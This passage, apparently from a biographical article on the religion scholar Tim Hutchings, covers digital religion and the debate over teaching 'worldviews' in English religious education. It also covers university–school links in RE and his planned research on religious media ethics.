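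Hutchings and Clivaz argued that the digital humanities should include research on digital religion, because churches and Christian companies were already digitising the religion that scholars study, often for much larger audiences than academic projects reach. People had installed the Bible app YouVersion on almost 450 million devices.

This makes the field very broad, since an ethnographer who prays in a chatroom may not use any computational tools. The editors accepted this breadth and thought a shared interest in how digital technology changes scholarship united the field more than any single method did. Clivaz had suggested that the word "digital" might eventually become unnecessary, as it had in "digital computer".

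They also took up a criticism from Maja van der Velden, who argues that standardised digital systems can erase people whose ways of knowing don't fit. Her research on an Aboriginal database showed that designers can avoid this with enough care. Hutchings and Clivaz thought scholars of religion, like others in the humanities, had barely begun to consider such effects in their own projects.

### Should schools teach worldviews?

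RE has a difficult position in English schools. The most recent law on its content, the Education Reform Act of 1988, requires local syllabuses to reflect the mainly Christian traditions of Great Britain while taking account of other principal religions. *Worldviews in Religious Education* (2020), a report from the Christian think tank Theos, cites a 2018 YouGov survey of 4,000 pupils. Only 12 per cent said they enjoyed RE a lot, a lower share than for any other subject except Citizenship.

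In 2018 the Commission on Religious Education, which the RE Council of England and Wales had established, proposed rebuilding the subject around worldviews and renaming it "Religion and Worldviews". It defined a worldview as a person's way of understanding, experiencing and responding to the world. Groups share "institutional" worldviews, which include religions and non-religious outlooks such as Humanism. A "personal" worldview may draw on one of these, several or none. A pupil who goes to Mass at Christmas, believes in reincarnation and takes her moral advice from her grandmother has a personal worldview that a textbook chapter on Catholicism would not cover.

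The proposal was partly a reaction against what scholars call the world religions paradigm, in which pupils study each religion as a separate package of beliefs, scriptures and leaders, using categories that come largely from Christianity. Teachers had tried adding non-religious belief systems before. Birmingham's 1975 syllabus included Humanism and Marxism, but it caused such a dispute that the city amended it.

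In February 2020, the RE Council commissioned Hutchings, Céline Benoit and Rachael Shillitoe to review how scholars had used the word "worldview". The council worked with TRS-UK, the national association for theology and religious studies in universities, to commission the review. The researchers had about ten weeks, and the first pandemic lockdown began partway through. They were not asked to define the word themselves or decide what schools should teach.

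*Worldview* (Benoit, Hutchings and Shillitoe, 2020) reviewed work in philosophy, anthropology, sociology, religious studies, Christian theology and religious education, and found no settled meaning for the term. Scholars repeatedly disagreed about whether a worldview is a set of ideas or a whole way of living. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the word for what people assume about reality, and "ethos" for the style of life they approve of. Talal Asad objected that Geertz had made belief a private state of mind, a view Asad considered modern and Christian. The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann pointed out that few people theorise about the world they live in.

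The dispute matters in a classroom because ideas are easier to teach and test than ways of living. The Barna Group, whose forecast about online religion Hutchings had criticised in his thesis, once measured how many American Christians held a "biblical worldview". It asked them to agree or disagree with a list of statements, and only 17 per cent met its criteria. A test like this could wrongly fail someone who prays every day but has muddled views on doctrine, and a school exam could easily do the same.

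The word also has a combative history. In 1898 the Dutch politician Abraham Kuyper described Christianity and modernism as two "life systems" in mortal combat, and called on Protestants to develop a worldview of their own. On this view, there is little point in talking to opponents, because they see an entirely different reality. By contrast, Ninian Smart, a scholar of religion whose ideas influenced RE, thought that studying religions and secular ideologies together would encourage tolerance and dialogue.

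Benoit and colleagues also found problems with the division between institutional and personal worldviews. It leaves out the communities in between, through which many people learn a religion. Institutional worldviews, with their sources, rituals and dogmas, can look very much like the old world religions under another name. Teachers may also find the division hard to use, since Judith Everington's research suggested that only a few RE teachers could distinguish organised non-religious worldviews from personal ones. The three reviewers acknowledged that their own work drew on few scholars from outside the West.

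The main objection to the worldview approach is that it takes attention away from religion. Philip Barnes argued that RE should explain the nature of religion and opposed including non-religious worldviews. Marius Felderhof would mention them only in relation to religion, for example as atheist criticisms of it. Some religious organisations worried that adding more worldviews would leave pupils knowing less about each.

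Mark Chater, a supporter of reform, replied that teachers should teach how worldviews operate instead of going through them one at a time. The commission took a similar position and kept "religion" in the subject's proposed name partly so that pupils would still learn what the category means. In the Theos report, Cooling, Bowie and Panjwani (2020) developed the idea further for the classroom. Trevor Cooling also chaired the RE Council, so he was defending a reform in which he was closely involved. Introducing the report in *No such thing as a view from nowhere*, Oldfield (2020) argued that nobody experiences the world neutrally, because everyone sees it through their past, communities and values, which would mean that non-religious pupils also have worldviews to examine.

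This reply deals with the practical concern better than with Barnes's objection. Barnes could agree that everyone has a worldview and still think that RE should be about religion. Even the practical reply depends on teachers changing how they organise lessons. Ulrich Riegel and Eva-Maria Delling found that religious education in German schools still mostly dealt with organised religion.

In *Religion and Worldviews* (2021), Hutchings, Benoit and Shillitoe took up three questions from their review: how worldview relates to religion, whether the concept helps with the study of non-religion, and whether teachers can use it effectively. The article is in a 2021 journal volume but appeared online in November 2022. The three researchers called for curriculum designers to pay more attention to teachers and pupils. Shillitoe's research with Anna Strhan in primary schools supported this call, having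 found that children often disregarded the line adults drew between religion and non-religion and made their own sense of both.

### Universities and schools

Benoit, now an assistant professor at the University of Nottingham, continued to work with Hutchings on RE. In a 2023 article, they argued that the separation of university departments from school RE harms both. Departments of theology and religious studies have been losing students. Schools struggle to recruit and keep specialist RE teachers, and many trainees now qualify outside universities. As a result, many people who teach RE have no connection with academic research on religion.

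In 1999 Denise Cush, a specialist in RE, complained that university scholars patronised the subject as a "little sister". Benoit and Hutchings thought lecturers had a lot to learn from schoolteachers about teaching, curriculum design and what pupils enjoy, and did not want academics simply to pass their knowledge down. Better contact would also help lecturers avoid repeating what students had already covered at school.

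They welcomed the worldview approach because it draws on several academic disciplines and includes non-religion, as university courses do. Barnes sees this resemblance as part of the problem, because he thinks RE should contribute to pupils' moral and social development, which university religious studies does not attempt. He also thinks that copying universities has made RE less relevant to pupils. Closer ties with universities could improve teachers' knowledge but might not settle this disagreement about the subject's purpose.

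Hutchings and Benoit have both served as schools liaison officers on the executive committee of TRS-UK. The association has produced videos about graduates' careers and, with the National Association of Teachers of Religious Education, a webpage that helps teachers contact their nearest university department. In 2023 Hutchings and Benoit organised a one-day workshop in Nottingham for supporters and critics of the worldview approach. Forty-seven teachers and academics attended. Culham St Gabriel's Trust, an RE charity, paid for travel. The organisers left much of the day free for conversation and let participants propose some of the topics.

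The 21 people who returned feedback forms were very positive, and suggested mentoring for teachers and more funding for their research degrees. But people who give up a day to discuss RE are already interested in it, and the non-specialists who teach much of the subject will probably be harder to reach. Hutchings is now studying how teachers have responded to the worldview debate and how they teach worldviews in class, which may provide some of the evidence he and his colleagues had asked for.

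### Media ethics

Hutchings is also planning a research programme on how religious communities think ethically about media and technology. According to his staff page, he wants to know how these communities teach ethics through digital media, which principles they follow in trying to keep their own media use healthy, and how they think media help or hinder a flourishing society.

Guardians of Ancora is relevant to the question about teaching because Barfield described lighting the Spire as a rehearsal for doing good in the real world. The other two questions depart more from Hutchings's earlier work. They concern the moral judgements that communities make about media, whereas much of that work examined what people did with digital media and how designers tried to influence them. The programme will also cover several religions, while the groups he has studied so far are mainly Christian.

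Hutchings has no known publication or public statement on artificial intelligence. Nottingham's press office lists his expertise as religion and digital media, religion and the news, online churches and communities, and death and grief online.
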